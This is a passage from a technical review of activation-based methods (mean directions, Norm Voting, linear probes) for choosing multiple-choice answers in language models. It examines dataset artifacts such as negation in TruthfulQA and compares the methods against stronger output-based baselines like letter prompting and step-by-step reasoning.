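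On biology, the ARC direction even beat one fitted to MMLU's own biology questions. The MMLU direction added 7.7 points for Gemma, made no difference for Qwen, and lowered Llama's score by 2.7 points. Armstrong and colleagues point out that MMLU's validation sets are small, typically 10 to 30 questions per subject, and contain more borderline cases.

The method's clear failure is on HellaSwag, where a direction fitted to HellaSwag itself raised accuracy by about 6 points for Qwen but lowered it by 4.7 points for Gemma and 16.4 for Llama.

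### Separate kinds of correctness or separate datasets

To explain this pattern, Armstrong and colleagues measure the cosine between the directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Between the ARC, MMLU biology and TruthfulQA directions, every cosine was below 0.16 in absolute value in three of the five models, and the highest in any model was 0.31. They conclude that models represent factual correctness, commonsense coherence and "calibrated truthfulness" in nearly independent subspaces.

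A simpler explanation is that each direction fits its own dataset, including the topics, the style of the answers and how the wrong answers were produced. The experiment uses only TruthfulQA to represent truthfulness and only HellaSwag to represent coherence, so it can't show whether a direction tracks a kind of correctness or the features of one dataset. The evidence for a coherence direction is especially weak, because the direction fitted to HellaSwag didn't beat log-probability in two of three models.

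The cosines between directions don't match the proposed categories either. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the ARC and MMLU biology directions are nearly perpendicular, yet Armstrong and colleagues class both as factual correctness, and using the ARC direction adds 20 points on biology. If two datasets can share a kind of correctness when their directions are nearly perpendicular, a cosine near zero can't show that ARC and TruthfulQA involve different kinds.

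Noise alone would lower the cosines. If two thirds of the squared length of Llama 3.1 8B's ARC vector is noise, directions from two different sets of 50 ARC questions would have a cosine of about one third. Llama 3.1 8B also shows the cleanest separation between datasets, with no cosine above 0.10. Repeated fits on the same dataset would be a useful control, as they would for Park and colleagues' angles.

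Even without noise, the plain cosine is a poor guide to whether two directions rank answers alike. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, weight it by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the activations:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

The weighted cosine is the correlation between the scores that two directions give to the same data. Suppose the directions are (1, 3) and (1, −3), and the activations have a variance of 1 in the first dimension and 0.01 in the second. The plain cosine is −0.8, but the weighted cosine is 0.83, because the directions differ only in the second dimension, where the activations hardly vary. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variance in how well probes transferred, while the plain cosine explained 56%.

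Changing the wording of the prompt can also make directions nearly perpendicular, even when the facts stay the same. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", with and without a preceding question about whether the statement is correct. For simple factual statements, the two probes were almost perpendicular. Armstrong and colleagues used one prompt format throughout, so prompt wording doesn't explain their cosines, but the result shows that directions can be nearly perpendicular without representing different kinds of truth.

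However, Azizian and colleagues had already found differences between datasets. Their probes for seven tasks mostly had low cosines with one another and transferred poorly. The probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which both contain general-knowledge questions, had a cosine above 0.7 and transferred well. Probes for biology questions did not transfer well to or from general knowledge, although both concern factual correctness. This split matches a difference in subject matter better than a difference in the kind of correctness.

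An older experiment is harder to reconcile with a separate subspace for truthfulness. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) also took a direction from 50 ARC examples and applied it to TruthfulQA. They prompted the model about how truthful an answer was. The direction was the main axis of variation among differences between activations, and they used labels only to choose its sign and the layer. Accuracy for Llama 2 Chat rose from 31.0% to 55.0% with 7 billion parameters, from 35.9% to 49.6% with 13 billion and from 29.9% to 65.9% with 70 billion.

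These gains of 14 to 36 points are larger than the 5 to 13 that Armstrong and colleagues got from ARC, though the models and methods differ. Asking about truthfulness may bring the two datasets' directions closer together. It may also produce much of the gain without any direction. When Zou and colleagues had the 13-billion-parameter model rate each answer's truthfulness in words, and scored the answers by the probabilities of those words, the model reached 50.3%.

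Other results suggest that models have both shared and dataset-specific directions. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on plain factual statements and found that they also worked on answers to MMLU and TriviaQA questions. Ying and colleagues found that probes transferred well between factual, logical, fictional and other statements, but hardly at all to cases where a model changed its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all of these together did well on all of them. A probe's failure to transfer therefore doesn't prove that no common direction exists, because training on one dataset may not find it.

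The best test of Armstrong and colleagues' interpretation would use a second set of misconception questions, written by different people in a different style. If models have a direction for truthfulness, the direction found with TruthfulQA should also work on those questions. Until someone runs that test, the simpler explanation accounts for their results.

### An AUROC of 0.693

Armstrong and colleagues also used the ARC direction to judge single answers. They scored 1,999 question-answer pairs from 500 ARC questions with Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The direction had an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for log-probability.

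AUROC is a pairwise figure, so they are mistaken in describing this result as the correct answer beating all three wrong answers on 69.3% of questions, against 33.3% for guessing. The share of questions on which that happens is the selection accuracy, which was 61.1% for this model and would be 25% for guessing.

The method is better at choosing answers than its AUROC suggests. If the scores were normally distributed and independent of the question, an AUROC of 0.693 would imply a selection accuracy of about 46%. The actual accuracy is probably higher because some questions shift the scores of all their options together, as Liu and colleagues found for single units on PIQA.

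### Answers the model has written

In a final experiment, Armstrong and colleagues had a model write five answers to each of a set of TriviaQA questions and used the ARC direction to pick one. This gave 35.3% accuracy, compared with 36.0% when the model wrote one answer by always taking the most probable next token. Always picking a correct answer when there was one would have given 46.7%. These percentages match 53, 54 and 70 correct answers out of 150, so the first two results may differ by only one question.

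They blame the difference in format. ARC's answers are short, while the model's own were often full sentences of varying length, so the last token comes at the end of a different kind of text. They suggest fitting the direction to answers in the same format but did not try it. A change of dataset and the choice of wrong answers, which were likely enough under the model for it to generate them, could also have contributed.

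Other experiments suggest that probes can help choose among a model's sampled answers, but not by much. In *Inside-Out* (2025), using a probe to choose among 1,000 sampled answers improved accuracy by an average of 12% (for example, from 20% to 22.4%) over generating one answer by always taking the most probable token. Choosing the most common answer, or majority voting, improved it by 3.9%. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found that probes did not consistently beat majority voting. With 32 sampled answers per TriviaQA question, the probe scored 77.8% and voting 77.1% on one model, while on another the probe scored 71.7% and voting 72.8%. Choosing a correct answer whenever the samples included one would have scored 87.9% and 84.4%, respectively.

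## Whether gains on TruthfulQA reflect truth or patterns in the dataset

Norm Voting, the paired probes and the mean direction all make some of their largest gains on TruthfulQA. A method that does well there may be detecting truth, the way Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), who wrote the questions and answers, tend to phrase a correct answer, or both. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that the options alone are enough to identify many of the correct answers, and that some probes trained on this benchmark learn its style.

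### Rules that never see the question

In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Turner and Kurzeja (2025) examined 256 questions in the MC1 format and found two rules that often pick the correct option without using the question. The first rule eliminates every option that implies another one, since only one option can be correct. For example, three of the four options for a question about whether water can be turned into wine are that miracles allow it, that Jesus did it, and that it is possible. If either of the first two were correct, the third would be too, so the rule eliminates both and leaves two options.

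The second rule picks the option least like the others. For example, in a question about staring at your own reflection in a lake, five options involve falling in, drowning, dying or falling in love with yourself, and the sixth is that nothing happens.

Random guessing gets 22.4% on these questions. Without reading the question, always choosing the odd one out gets 73%, and applying whichever rule leaves fewer options gets 79.6%. The two rule-based scores rely on hand labels of which options each rule selects, and a labelling error may make 79.6% slightly too high. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 66.6% when it applied the rules itself, also without the question. GPT-4 scored about 60% at its release when given the question.

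Both rules compare options with each other, so not every method could use them. Norm Voting and the mean direction put each option in its own input, so the activations for one option can't depend on the others. Park and colleagues' probes use activations from the end of a prompt that lists four options, and those activations could already encode which option is the odd one out. Methods that score options separately can still benefit indirectly, because the odd option often has a feature that is visible on its own, such as the denial in "Nothing happens".

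### The revised version

Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, responded with a version that gives each question one correct and one wrong answer, so there is no odd one out. They explain that many of the original answers were paraphrases because they were meant as references for judging free text, where good coverage helps. For the new version, they selected each wrong answer by hand to express the misconception and, where possible, to match the correct answer in format and length.

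Evans and colleagues think most earlier scores are still valid. Models' scores on the old and new versions correlate closely, and nearly all models do better on the new one. They argue that if the old version's extra options had helped models narrow down the answer, capable models should have done better on that version.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because guessing gets 50% on the new version. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and picks the correct option on a share $g$ of the rest. Then

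$$\text{old score} = k + (1-k)\,g, \qquad \text{new score} = k + (1-k)\times 0.5.$$

The new score is higher whenever $g$ is below 0.5. A model could therefore use the rules to raise its success on unknown questions from 22% to 44% and still score higher on the new version. The comparison rules out heavy use of the rules but not moderate use.

A model that hasn't trained on TruthfulQA labels has no particular reason to favor the answer that differs from the others. Fitting a probe to the labels rewards any pattern that separates correct answers from wrong ones, which could include this one. Reassurance about models without that training therefore doesn't extend to probes.

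### Negation in the correct answers

The new version has a different weakness, because a classifier can often separate true answers from false ones without using the question. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a logistic regression on six features of an answer's text: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, the share of hedging words such as "probably", the number of words, their average length, and how often words repeat. When tested on questions it hadn't trained on, the classifier labelled 68.9% of answers correctly as true or false, with an AUROC of 0.715.

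Most of this comes from negation. A quarter of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false answers. The word "nothing" occurs in 61 of the 790 true answers and in none of the false ones. Without the two negation features, accuracy falls to 58.2%. Namjoo and colleagues point out that the pattern isn't simply due to careless writing, since the right answer is often to deny a misconception. But a method that favours denials would do well on TruthfulQA even if it couldn't distinguish misconceptions from true beliefs.

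Armstrong and colleagues argue that a trained probe can overfit to spurious features while an average cannot. Averaging does reduce the effect of accidents in a small sample, but it preserves any feature that is more common in correct answers throughout the dataset. If opening with a negation adds a vector $v$ to an answer's activation, the average difference between true and false answers in the revised version is

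$$\bar d = d_{\text{other}} + (0.25 - 0.06)\,v = d_{\text{other}} + 0.19\,v,$$

where $d_{\text{other}}$ covers everything else that differs. If $v$ is perpendicular to $d_{\text{other}}$, every new option that opens with a negation gets a higher score, whether it is true or not. How much this matters depends on the length of $v$ relative to $d_{\text{other}}$, which nobody seems to have measured.

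The same statistics cast doubt on Armstrong and colleagues' description of their TruthfulQA direction as separating calibrated answers from overconfident ones. Hedging words make up only about 0.5% of the words in true answers and 0.2% in false ones, and removing hedging as a feature lowers the text classifier's accuracy by less than a point. True and false answers in TruthfulQA differ much more in how often they contain a denial than in how cautiously they are worded.

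### Options-only accuracy on other benchmarks

Other multiple-choice datasets share this problem. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B to pick the correct option without seeing the question. They tested it on items it hadn't trained on, from datasets including MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, which are harder tests with up to ten options, and GoldenSwag, a subset of HellaSwag that other researchers had selected to reduce such problems.

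| Benchmark | Guessing | Options only |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, revised | 50% | 83% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |

The 83% score on TruthfulQA reflects both style and knowledge. Many of the benchmark's answers are complete claims, such as "watermelon seeds pass through your digestive system", which a model can recognise as true without seeing the question. The 68.9% score from six features is lower, but it is better evidence of a pattern in style because those features contain no facts.

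GoldenSwag, a filtered version of HellaSwag, shows how hard these patterns are to remove. Without the question, prompted models scored lower on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the fine-tuned model scored higher. Filtering may therefore prevent one way of exploiting the answer options but not others.

HellaSwag also provides some evidence that such patterns don't explain every gain. The correct answer is even easier to guess from the options alone in HellaSwag than in TruthfulQA, yet neither the mean direction nor Norm Voting consistently beat log-probability scoring on HellaSwag. However, its patterns may be too subtle to find with the 30 or 50 questions that these methods use. Chandak and colleagues used the whole training set, and negation in TruthfulQA is a much simpler pattern. Log-probability scoring may also already benefit from HellaSwag's patterns.

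### Inferring the question

A model that does well without seeing the question isn't necessarily relying on style. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four models only the options of ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag questions, along with 5 to 25 solved examples in the same form. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the model did significantly better than always choosing the most frequent letter. The largest gain was 33 points, for Llama 2 70B on HellaSwag, where people wrote the correct endings and a model wrote the wrong ones.

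They tested three explanations. To check whether the models had memorised the answer letters, they kept the question but removed the options or made them all identical. Accuracy was almost never above the baseline, so this kind of memorisation explains little. They also had the models judge each option separately. On ARC and MMLU, this worked less well than showing all the options together, which suggests that the models were comparing them.

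In a final test, each model wrote a question to fit the options and then answered it. This was about as accurate as answering directly from the options. In a sample of Llama 2's correct answers on ARC, 43 of the invented questions were answerable from the options, and 42% of those had the same meaning as the original. Someone shown "basalt, iron, magma, quartz" might likewise guess that the question is about what the Earth is made of.

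Balepur and colleagues conclude that inferring the question can't account for all of the options-only accuracy. The questions answered correctly from the options alone only partly overlapped with those answered correctly by first inferring the question. Agreement between the two methods averaged 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When an invented question was answerable but differed from the original, a person answering it scored 29%, barely above guessing.

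For activation-based methods, the reply mainly affects how to interpret a test that leaves out the question. When the model sees all the options together, as with Park and colleagues' probes, a good result could come from the model reconstructing the question from them. This is less likely when each option is scored separately, because the model has only one option to work from.

### Where each method's labels came from

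The concern about fitted patterns applies unequally, because the methods used different labelled examples for their TruthfulQA results:

| Method | Source of labels | Options in one input |
|---|---|---|
| Mean direction (Armstrong and colleagues) | 50 TruthfulQA questions | No |
| Paired probes (Park and colleagues) | TruthfulQA | Yes |
| Probes on attention heads (Li and colleagues) | TruthfulQA | No |
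| Norm Voting (Ho and colleagues) | 30 ARC-Easy questions | No |

The first three could all have learned that correct answers in TruthfulQA tend to be denials. The mean direction from ARC gained 5 to 13 points on TruthfulQA, and this gain can't come from fitting TruthfulQA's style. The mean direction from TruthfulQA itself gained much more, but most of that gain could come from fitting the style.

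Norm Voting is the best evidence that gains on TruthfulQA don't come only from dataset patterns, because Ho and colleagues got large gains without using its labels to choose heads. For style alone to explain this, heads that do well on school science questions would also have to favour the style of correct answers about misconceptions. That is possible, since a head can respond to completeness or negation as well as to content, but it would require a coincidence, whereas style could explain the other methods' gains without one.

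Liu and colleagues' test of TruthV makes this coincidence somewhat more plausible. The method still scored 55% on TruthfulQA after they replaced every noun, which removes most of an answer's subject matter but keeps its negations and sentence structure. At least for this related method, much of the signal on TruthfulQA doesn't depend on what the answer is about.

### Probes tested with the style reversed

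The most direct evidence that probes learn TruthfulQA's style comes from a test set that Namjoo and colleagues built with a language model and checked by hand. It has 131 new questions about misconceptions, each with a true and a false answer. The true answers are short, plain assertions, while the false ones are longer, open with a negation and contain a hedging word. One false answer begins "Nothing cleanses accumulated toxins like fresh juice". A second set of 131 factual questions has answers in a natural style.

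They trained linear classifiers on the activations of nine models, using TruthfulQA's true and false answers, and counted how often the true answer in a new pair got the higher score. They then repeated the training on a cleaned version of TruthfulQA. To clean it, they gave each pair $i$ the score

$$b_i = \sum_f |\beta_f|\,|\Delta_{i,f}|\;\mathbf{1}\big[\Delta_{i,f}\,\bar\Delta_f > 0\big],$$

where $\Delta_{i,f}$ is the difference between the true and the false answer in feature $f$, $\bar\Delta_f$ is the average difference over all pairs, and $\beta_f$ is the weight that the six-feature classifier gives the feature. A pair whose true answer has more negations gets a higher score. A pair whose false answer has more gets nothing for that feature. The algorithm removes the highest-scoring pair, refits the classifier and repeats until its AUROC is at most 0.53, then puts back any pairs that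 don't push it above this limit. Of the 790 pairs, 476 remain.

The table gives accuracy in percent for the six ordinary language models and the text classifier. Guessing gets 50%.

| Classifier | Reversed style, full training | Reversed style, cleaned training | Natural style, full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.7 | 45.0 | 63.4 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 42.7 | 63.4 | 64.1 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 43.5 | 58.0 | 61.1 |
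| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 47.3 | 51.9 | 67.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 58.8 | 57.3 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 58.8 | 63.4 | 66.4 |
| Six text features | 0.0 | 0.0 | 59.5 |

The Llama probe picked the false answer almost three times out of four when the false answer had the style of a true one. Cleaning the training data raised its accuracy on these questions by 18 percentage points. Training on a random 476 pairs didn't help (24.2% accuracy), so the improvement depended on which pairs the researchers removed. Cleaning produced a statistically significant improvement in five of the nine models. Accuracy on the natural questions didn't change significantly for any of them.

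The last column also shows that, on ordinary factual questions, probes with access to a language model's activations were only 2 to 8 points more accurate than predictions from six features of the text.

However, some of the low scores on the reversed answers may reflect confusing sentences, because asserting a myth with many negations produces convoluted text. An automatic check also flagged 40 of 111 false answers because the rewriting might have changed the claim, but the researchers kept them after checking them against sources. Confusing sentences don't explain the benefit of cleaning, since both versions of each probe were tested on the same answers.

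These probes also differ from those used in the selection methods. For the language models, Namjoo and colleagues averaged the last layer's activations over all tokens, while Armstrong and colleagues used the last token's activations at an earlier layer. Averaging over all tokens may preserve more about individual words and less about whether the whole claim is true. The result shows that a linear probe can learn TruthfulQA's style, but it doesn't show how much of any published selection gain comes from that style.

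### Controls that would separate the explanations

No published study of a method that selects answers from activations seems to include a full set of controls for dataset patterns, though most of these controls would take few resources to run.

The simplest check is to train a classifier on the text alone, using the same labels and selection rule. For the mean direction, the classifier would be trained on negation, length and similar features from the same 50 questions, and the option it scored highest would be chosen. If it reached 60% on MC1 and the direction reached 80%, only the 20-point difference would need an explanation that involves the model. The classifier has to be simple, because a pretrained one would bring in facts learned during pretraining.

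Another control is to fit and test the probe on the options without the question. The result is easy to interpret on ARC, where an option such as "iron" is neither true nor false by itself. On TruthfulQA, only a fall to chance accuracy would be clear, because it would rule out patterns in the options as the explanation for the original result. High accuracy could come from either the style of the options or the truth of a self-contained claim. Replacing the question with an unrelated one instead of removing it, as Balepur and colleagues did in one of their baselines, would keep the input format the same.

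Matching the style of the answers avoids this ambiguity. One could fit the direction only on questions where the true and false answers contain the same number of negations, or use the 476 cleaned pairs. But cleaning also changes the mix of topics. It keeps 78 of 100 questions in the general misconceptions category but only 6 of 22 about superstitions, where "nothing happens" is often correct. Comparing against a random subset with the same mix of topics would show whether a drop in accuracy comes from the style or the topics.

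The revised test is most useful for the paired probes, because it removes the comparisons between several options. It is less useful for methods that score options separately, because the difference in negation remains. Scores on the two versions also need converting before they can be compared. Under the normal model used earlier for choosing among several options, 80% with four or five options corresponds to 91% to 93% with two. A direction that scored 80% on both versions would therefore have done worse than expected on the revised one, either because it relied on features that the revision removed or because the remaining wrong answers are harder.

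Norm Voting would be the easiest method to test because researchers could run it unchanged on the cleaned pairs and the reversed-style questions without collecting new labels.

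## How the gain depends on the comparison

Even on a dataset without stylistic patterns, the gain from using activations depends on the baseline. On ARC's Challenge part, Armstrong and colleagues' mean direction raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 45.6% with log-probability scoring to 59.0%. Park and colleagues got 85.0% from the same model with letter prompting, and a probe on the activations from that prompt added only 0.2 points. The 13.4-point gain over log-probability scoring suggests that the activations contain a lot of information missing from the output, while the 0.2-point gain over letter prompting suggests that they contain almost none.

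The two tests differ in one respect. ARC questions nearly always have four options, but Park and colleagues list three. Their 7,032 test inputs equal six orders of 1,172 questions, the size of the full test set, so they probably dropped one wrong option from each. This makes the task easier, but not by much. Suppose the model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses on the rest. Then

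$$k + \frac{1-k}{3} = 0.85, \qquad k = 0.775,$$

and with four options it would score $0.775 + 0.225/4$, or 83%. The normal model used earlier for choosing among several options gives about 80%.

Gu and colleagues report four-option scores for a closely related model, the base version of Llama 3 8B. The table lists these scores beside the other results.

| Method | Model | Options | Labelled questions | Accuracy (%) |
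|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, divided by length | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 4 | none | 45.6 |
| Mean direction | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 4 | 50 | 59.0 |
| Log-probability, divided by length | Llama 3 8B | 4 | 25, in the prompt | 60.2 |
| Letter prompting | Llama 3 8B | 4 | 5, in the prompt | 79.3 |
| Letter prompting | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | none | 85.0 |
| Probe on the letter prompt | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | about 1,100 | 85.2 |

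Each of these letter-prompting scores is about 20 points higher than the mean direction's. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the mean direction does much better, at 80.0%, but letter prompting is still ahead. It scored 90.9% with three options, which corresponds to roughly 88% to 90% with four.

### Stronger forms of log-probability scoring

Armstrong and colleagues divide each option's log-probability by the option's length. This works better than the plain sum, but Gu and colleagues found that subtracting the option's log-probability without the question worked best on ARC-Challenge for 10 of 15 models. In results they collected from other publications, Llama 2 7B scored 45.9% with division by length and 48.5% with the subtraction, and MPT-7B scored 42.6% and 46.5%, all without solved examples. Different groups ran these tests, so other details may also have varied.

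Solved examples in the prompt help more. With 25 examples and division by length, Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 45.9% to 53.1%, and Llama 2 13B's from 49.4% to 59.4%. If Llama 3.1 8B improves by a similar amount, examples alone would close more than half of the 13-point gap between log-probability scoring and the mean direction. The mean direction uses 50 labelled questions, so it is fair to give log-probability scoring 25.

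### Showing all the options

*In Case You Missed It* (Borchmann, 2024) tested a dozen models on ARC's Challenge part, both by scoring each option separately and by showing all the options in the prompt. Showing all the options raised accuracy from 54.1% to 74.6% for Mistral 7B and from 64.2% to 91.3% for Llama 3 70B. A change of format can therefore be mistaken for progress between models. Meta reported 57.4% for Llama 2 70B and 92.9% for Llama 3 70B, but apparently switched formats between the two. With all the options shown to both models, Borchmann measured 79.6% and 91.3%, a lead of about 12 points rather than 35.

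Some questions make little sense without the alternatives. If the question is which item has the greatest mass, a model can't judge "puppy" without knowing whether the other options include a lizard or an elephant. Borchmann had GPT-4o classify the questions, and it put 31% of the Challenge part in this group. Scoring with the mean direction has the same problem as log-probability scoring, because both score each option separately.

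But the handicap can't be total, because the mean direction reached 80.0% with Qwen 2.5 7B, and a method that guessed on that 31% of questions and got all the others right would score only 77%. A model can still use the fact that elephants are heavier than most things, or GPT-4o may have put too many questions in the group.

Norm Voting also looks different next to a stronger baseline. On three of its datasets, Gu and colleagues tested the base version of Mistral 7B with five solved examples, using both formats and keeping the better score. Ho and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version, so the comparison is only approximate:

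| Dataset | Log-probability, no examples | Norm Voting, 30 labelled questions | Better output format, 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIQA | 46.9 | 70.7 | 71.3 |
| PIQA | 76.4 | 76.7 | 82.8 |
| HellaSwag | 75.3 | 63.4 | 83.0 |

On SIQA, Norm Voting's 24-point gain disappears when the baseline is letter prompting with five examples instead of log-probability scoring. On the other two datasets, log-probability scoring with examples is the better of the two output-based methods, and it beats Norm Voting.

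The gains on TruthfulQA shrink but don't disappear when the comparison is with letter prompting. Llama 3.1 8B scores 29% by log-probability in Armstrong and colleagues' test and 56.7% with letter prompting in Park and colleagues' four-option version. The mean direction reaches 80% and the probe 76.3%. Letter prompting therefore accounts for about half of the mean direction's gain over log-probability, and patterns in the answers' wording could explain some of the rest.

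Letter prompting isn't the strongest baseline for every model. On ARC-Challenge, the eight weakest models Gu and colleagues tested were close to chance with letters but above it when each answer was scored separately. OLMo 7B only began to handle the letter format on MMLU after training on about 400 billion tokens. Gu and colleagues therefore recommend running both formats and reporting the better result. This would also be sensible when testing activation-based methods.

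A letter-prompting score from a single prompt format is also uncertain. Rosenthal and colleagues gave models questions about images in 48 formats that differed only in their labels and punctuation. On one benchmark, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B ranged from 72.7% to 81.7%, and that of GPT-5.2-mini from 67.6% to 71.8%. The probe gains of 2.5 to 5.5 points that Park and colleagues report on reasoning tasks are smaller than the 9-point difference for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Park and colleagues also chose their prompt format to spread answers evenly across the options, not to maximize accuracy.

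### Asking the model whether an answer is true

One can also show the model one answer at a time, ask whether it is true, and choose the answer for which "true" gets the highest probability. This can help when a false answer is a common phrase, because the choice no longer depends on how probable the answer's text is. With a similar prompt, Llama 2 13B Chat did slightly better on TruthfulQA than the direction that Zou and colleagues found in its activations.

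In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) studied how probes differ from such queries, using GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which are very weak by current standards. Their datasets included BoolQ (yes/no questions), CREAK (true and false claims) and SciQ (science questions). For each SciQ question, they kept the correct answer and one wrong answer and compared the probabilities of the two texts. The table gives accuracy in percent.

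| Dataset | GPT2-XL, query | GPT2-XL, probe | GPT-J, query | GPT-J, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 61.8 | 62.9 | 61.8 | 62.5 |
| SciQ | 76.1 | 78.8 | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| CREAK | 51.1 | 63.5 | 50.4 | 71.0 |

They then sorted the disagreements by how much probability the query and the probe each gave to the correct answer. If models often encoded the correct answer but output another, the probe would often give the correct answer a high probability when the query gave it a low one. Only CREAK had many such cases, and it also had many probe errors. In most disagreements, the query or the probe was uncertain. On BoolQ and SciQ, the query was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse.

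Liu and colleagues attribute much of the probes' advantage to better calibration, meaning that answers with a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time. Better calibration doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. If a model gives "true" a probability of 0.9 but is right only 60% of the time, lowering the probability to 0.6 still leaves "true" ahead of "false". The answer changes only if the correction moves the probability across 0.5. This may have happened on CREAK, where the queries' accuracy was close to chance. Liu and colleagues suspect that a better prompt would have changed the results there.

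Later work supports this explanation for yes/no questions, since Villuri and colleagues got most of the probe's gain just by moving the threshold between "YES" and "NO". The explanation is a worse fit for the 20-point gap that Park and colleagues found on TruthfulQA.

Probes and queries also make different errors, so combining them can help. Liu and colleagues took a weighted average of the two probabilities,

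$$p = \lambda\, p_{\text{probe}} + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{query}},$$

and chose $\lambda$ on 500 validation examples. For GPT-J on SciQ, this raised accuracy from the probe's 88.6% to 90.5%. It beat the probe in four of six cases, though three of the four gains were under a point.

### Fine-tuning on the same labels

A probe learns from labelled examples, whereas a query without solved examples uses none. To make the comparison more even, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers and queried it again. The fine-tuned model was 6.9 points more accurate than the probe on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but 1.7 points less accurate on BoolQ. Tulchinskii and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuning Llama 2 7B removed most of the query-key score's advantage.

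Armstrong and colleagues didn't fine-tune the model on the 50 labelled questions used to compute the mean direction, so these results don't show how well fine-tuning would work with that set. Fine-tuning fits many more parameters than a probe does and could overfit to so few questions.

The papers differ widely in which comparisons they include. The next table shows, for selected experiments, how far the activation-based method was ahead of the strongest output-based method in the same paper.

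| Experiment | Output-based comparisons | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Mean direction on ARC (Armstrong and colleagues) | Log-probability | +10 to +32 |
| Norm Voting on three datasets (Ho and colleagues) | Log-probability, PriDe | −2 to +4 |
| Query-key score without solved examples (Tulchinskii and colleagues) | Letters, PriDe, log-probability | −14 to −2 |
| Truthfulness direction, Llama 2 13B Chat (Zou and colleagues) | Log-probability, asking about truthfulness | −0.7 |
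| Linear probes, GPT2-XL (*Cognitive Dissonance*) | Queries, fine-tuning | −6.9 to +1.1 |

The only experiment in the table with a large lead is also the only one whose sole comparison is log-probability scoring.

### Writing out the steps

On problems that need several steps, the most accurate alternative to the probe is to let the model write out its solution. In the GSM8K tests by Park and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 7B got 91.6% right this way, compared with 47.8% when it picked one of four letters and 50.3% for the probe. Lucky guesses inflate the last two figures. The same correction as for ARC lowers them to about 30% for picking a letter and 34% for the probe.

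*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) tested models on GSM8K without answer options. Llama 3.1 8B was right 9% of the time when it had to give only the final number and 85% when it reasoned step by step. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 20% and 90%.

Llama's multiple-choice score is close to what these figures imply. A model that knows 9% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest would score $0.09 + 0.91/4$, or 32%, and Park and colleagues measured 32.6%. For Qwen the same calculation gives 40%, so the options seem to help it a little, perhaps because some of them are implausible numbers.

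Reasoning also helps more than probing on most of the puzzles in BBH. It added between 11 and 42 points to Llama's accuracy on the algorithmic tasks used by Park and colleagues, where their probe added 5.5. But it lowered Llama's accuracy by 10 points on film recommendations and by 9 on humorous names, two tasks whose steps don't build on one another.

When a model answers directly, it has one pass through its layers after processing the question. If a problem requires a price, then a discount and then a total, the layers have to compute all three in that pass. If the model writes the price down first, later passes can attend to it and continue the calculation from there. If the layers never compute the total on the direct prompt, a probe can't extract it from their activations.

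Mehrafarin and Konstas looked for the missing information in the activations of the written reasoning, as follows:

1. Let the model reason step by step and store the activation at each token it writes.
2. Run the model on a prompt that asks for the answer alone, and replace the last token's activation in one late layer with a stored one.
3. Label the stored activation "recovering" if the model now answers correctly, and "failed" otherwise.
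4. Average the two groups for each question to get $c^+$ and $c^-$, and compute the direction $c^+ - 0.5\,c^-$.
5. Rotate the last token's original activation in the direct prompt to point along this direction, without changing its length.

Only 17% of the stored activations were recovering for Llama and 28% for Qwen. Even so, the rotation raised average accuracy over 25 tasks from 46% to 85% for Llama and from 52% to 86% for Qwen. With full reasoning, the models scored 69% and 77%. After the rotation, they wrote an average of 19 tokens per question, about a tenth as many as with full reasoning.

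Mehrafarin and Konstas conclude that writing out the whole chain of reasoning isn't the shortest route to the answer. However, their procedure sorts the activations using the correct answer to each test question. On a question with two possible answers, an activation that merely pushes the model towards "True" counts as recovering whenever "True" is correct, and averaging such activations gives a direction that encodes the answer. Rotating towards the opposite average, $c^-$, lowered accuracy to 9% and 16%, which supports this concern because guessing would score far higher on many of the tasks. On GSM8K, the direction seems to do more than encode the answer, since Llama still wrote an average of 39 tokens of calculation.

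Two further tests are more relevant to choosing answers without the reasoning or the labels. Using one direction per task, averaged over its questions, left Llama's accuracy at 46% and lowered Qwen's from 52% to 50%. Training a model to predict each question's direction from the direct prompt alone did not improve accuracy either. Such a prediction would fail if the direct pass never computes the missing information, but a first attempt could also fail for other reasons.

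### The cost of each method

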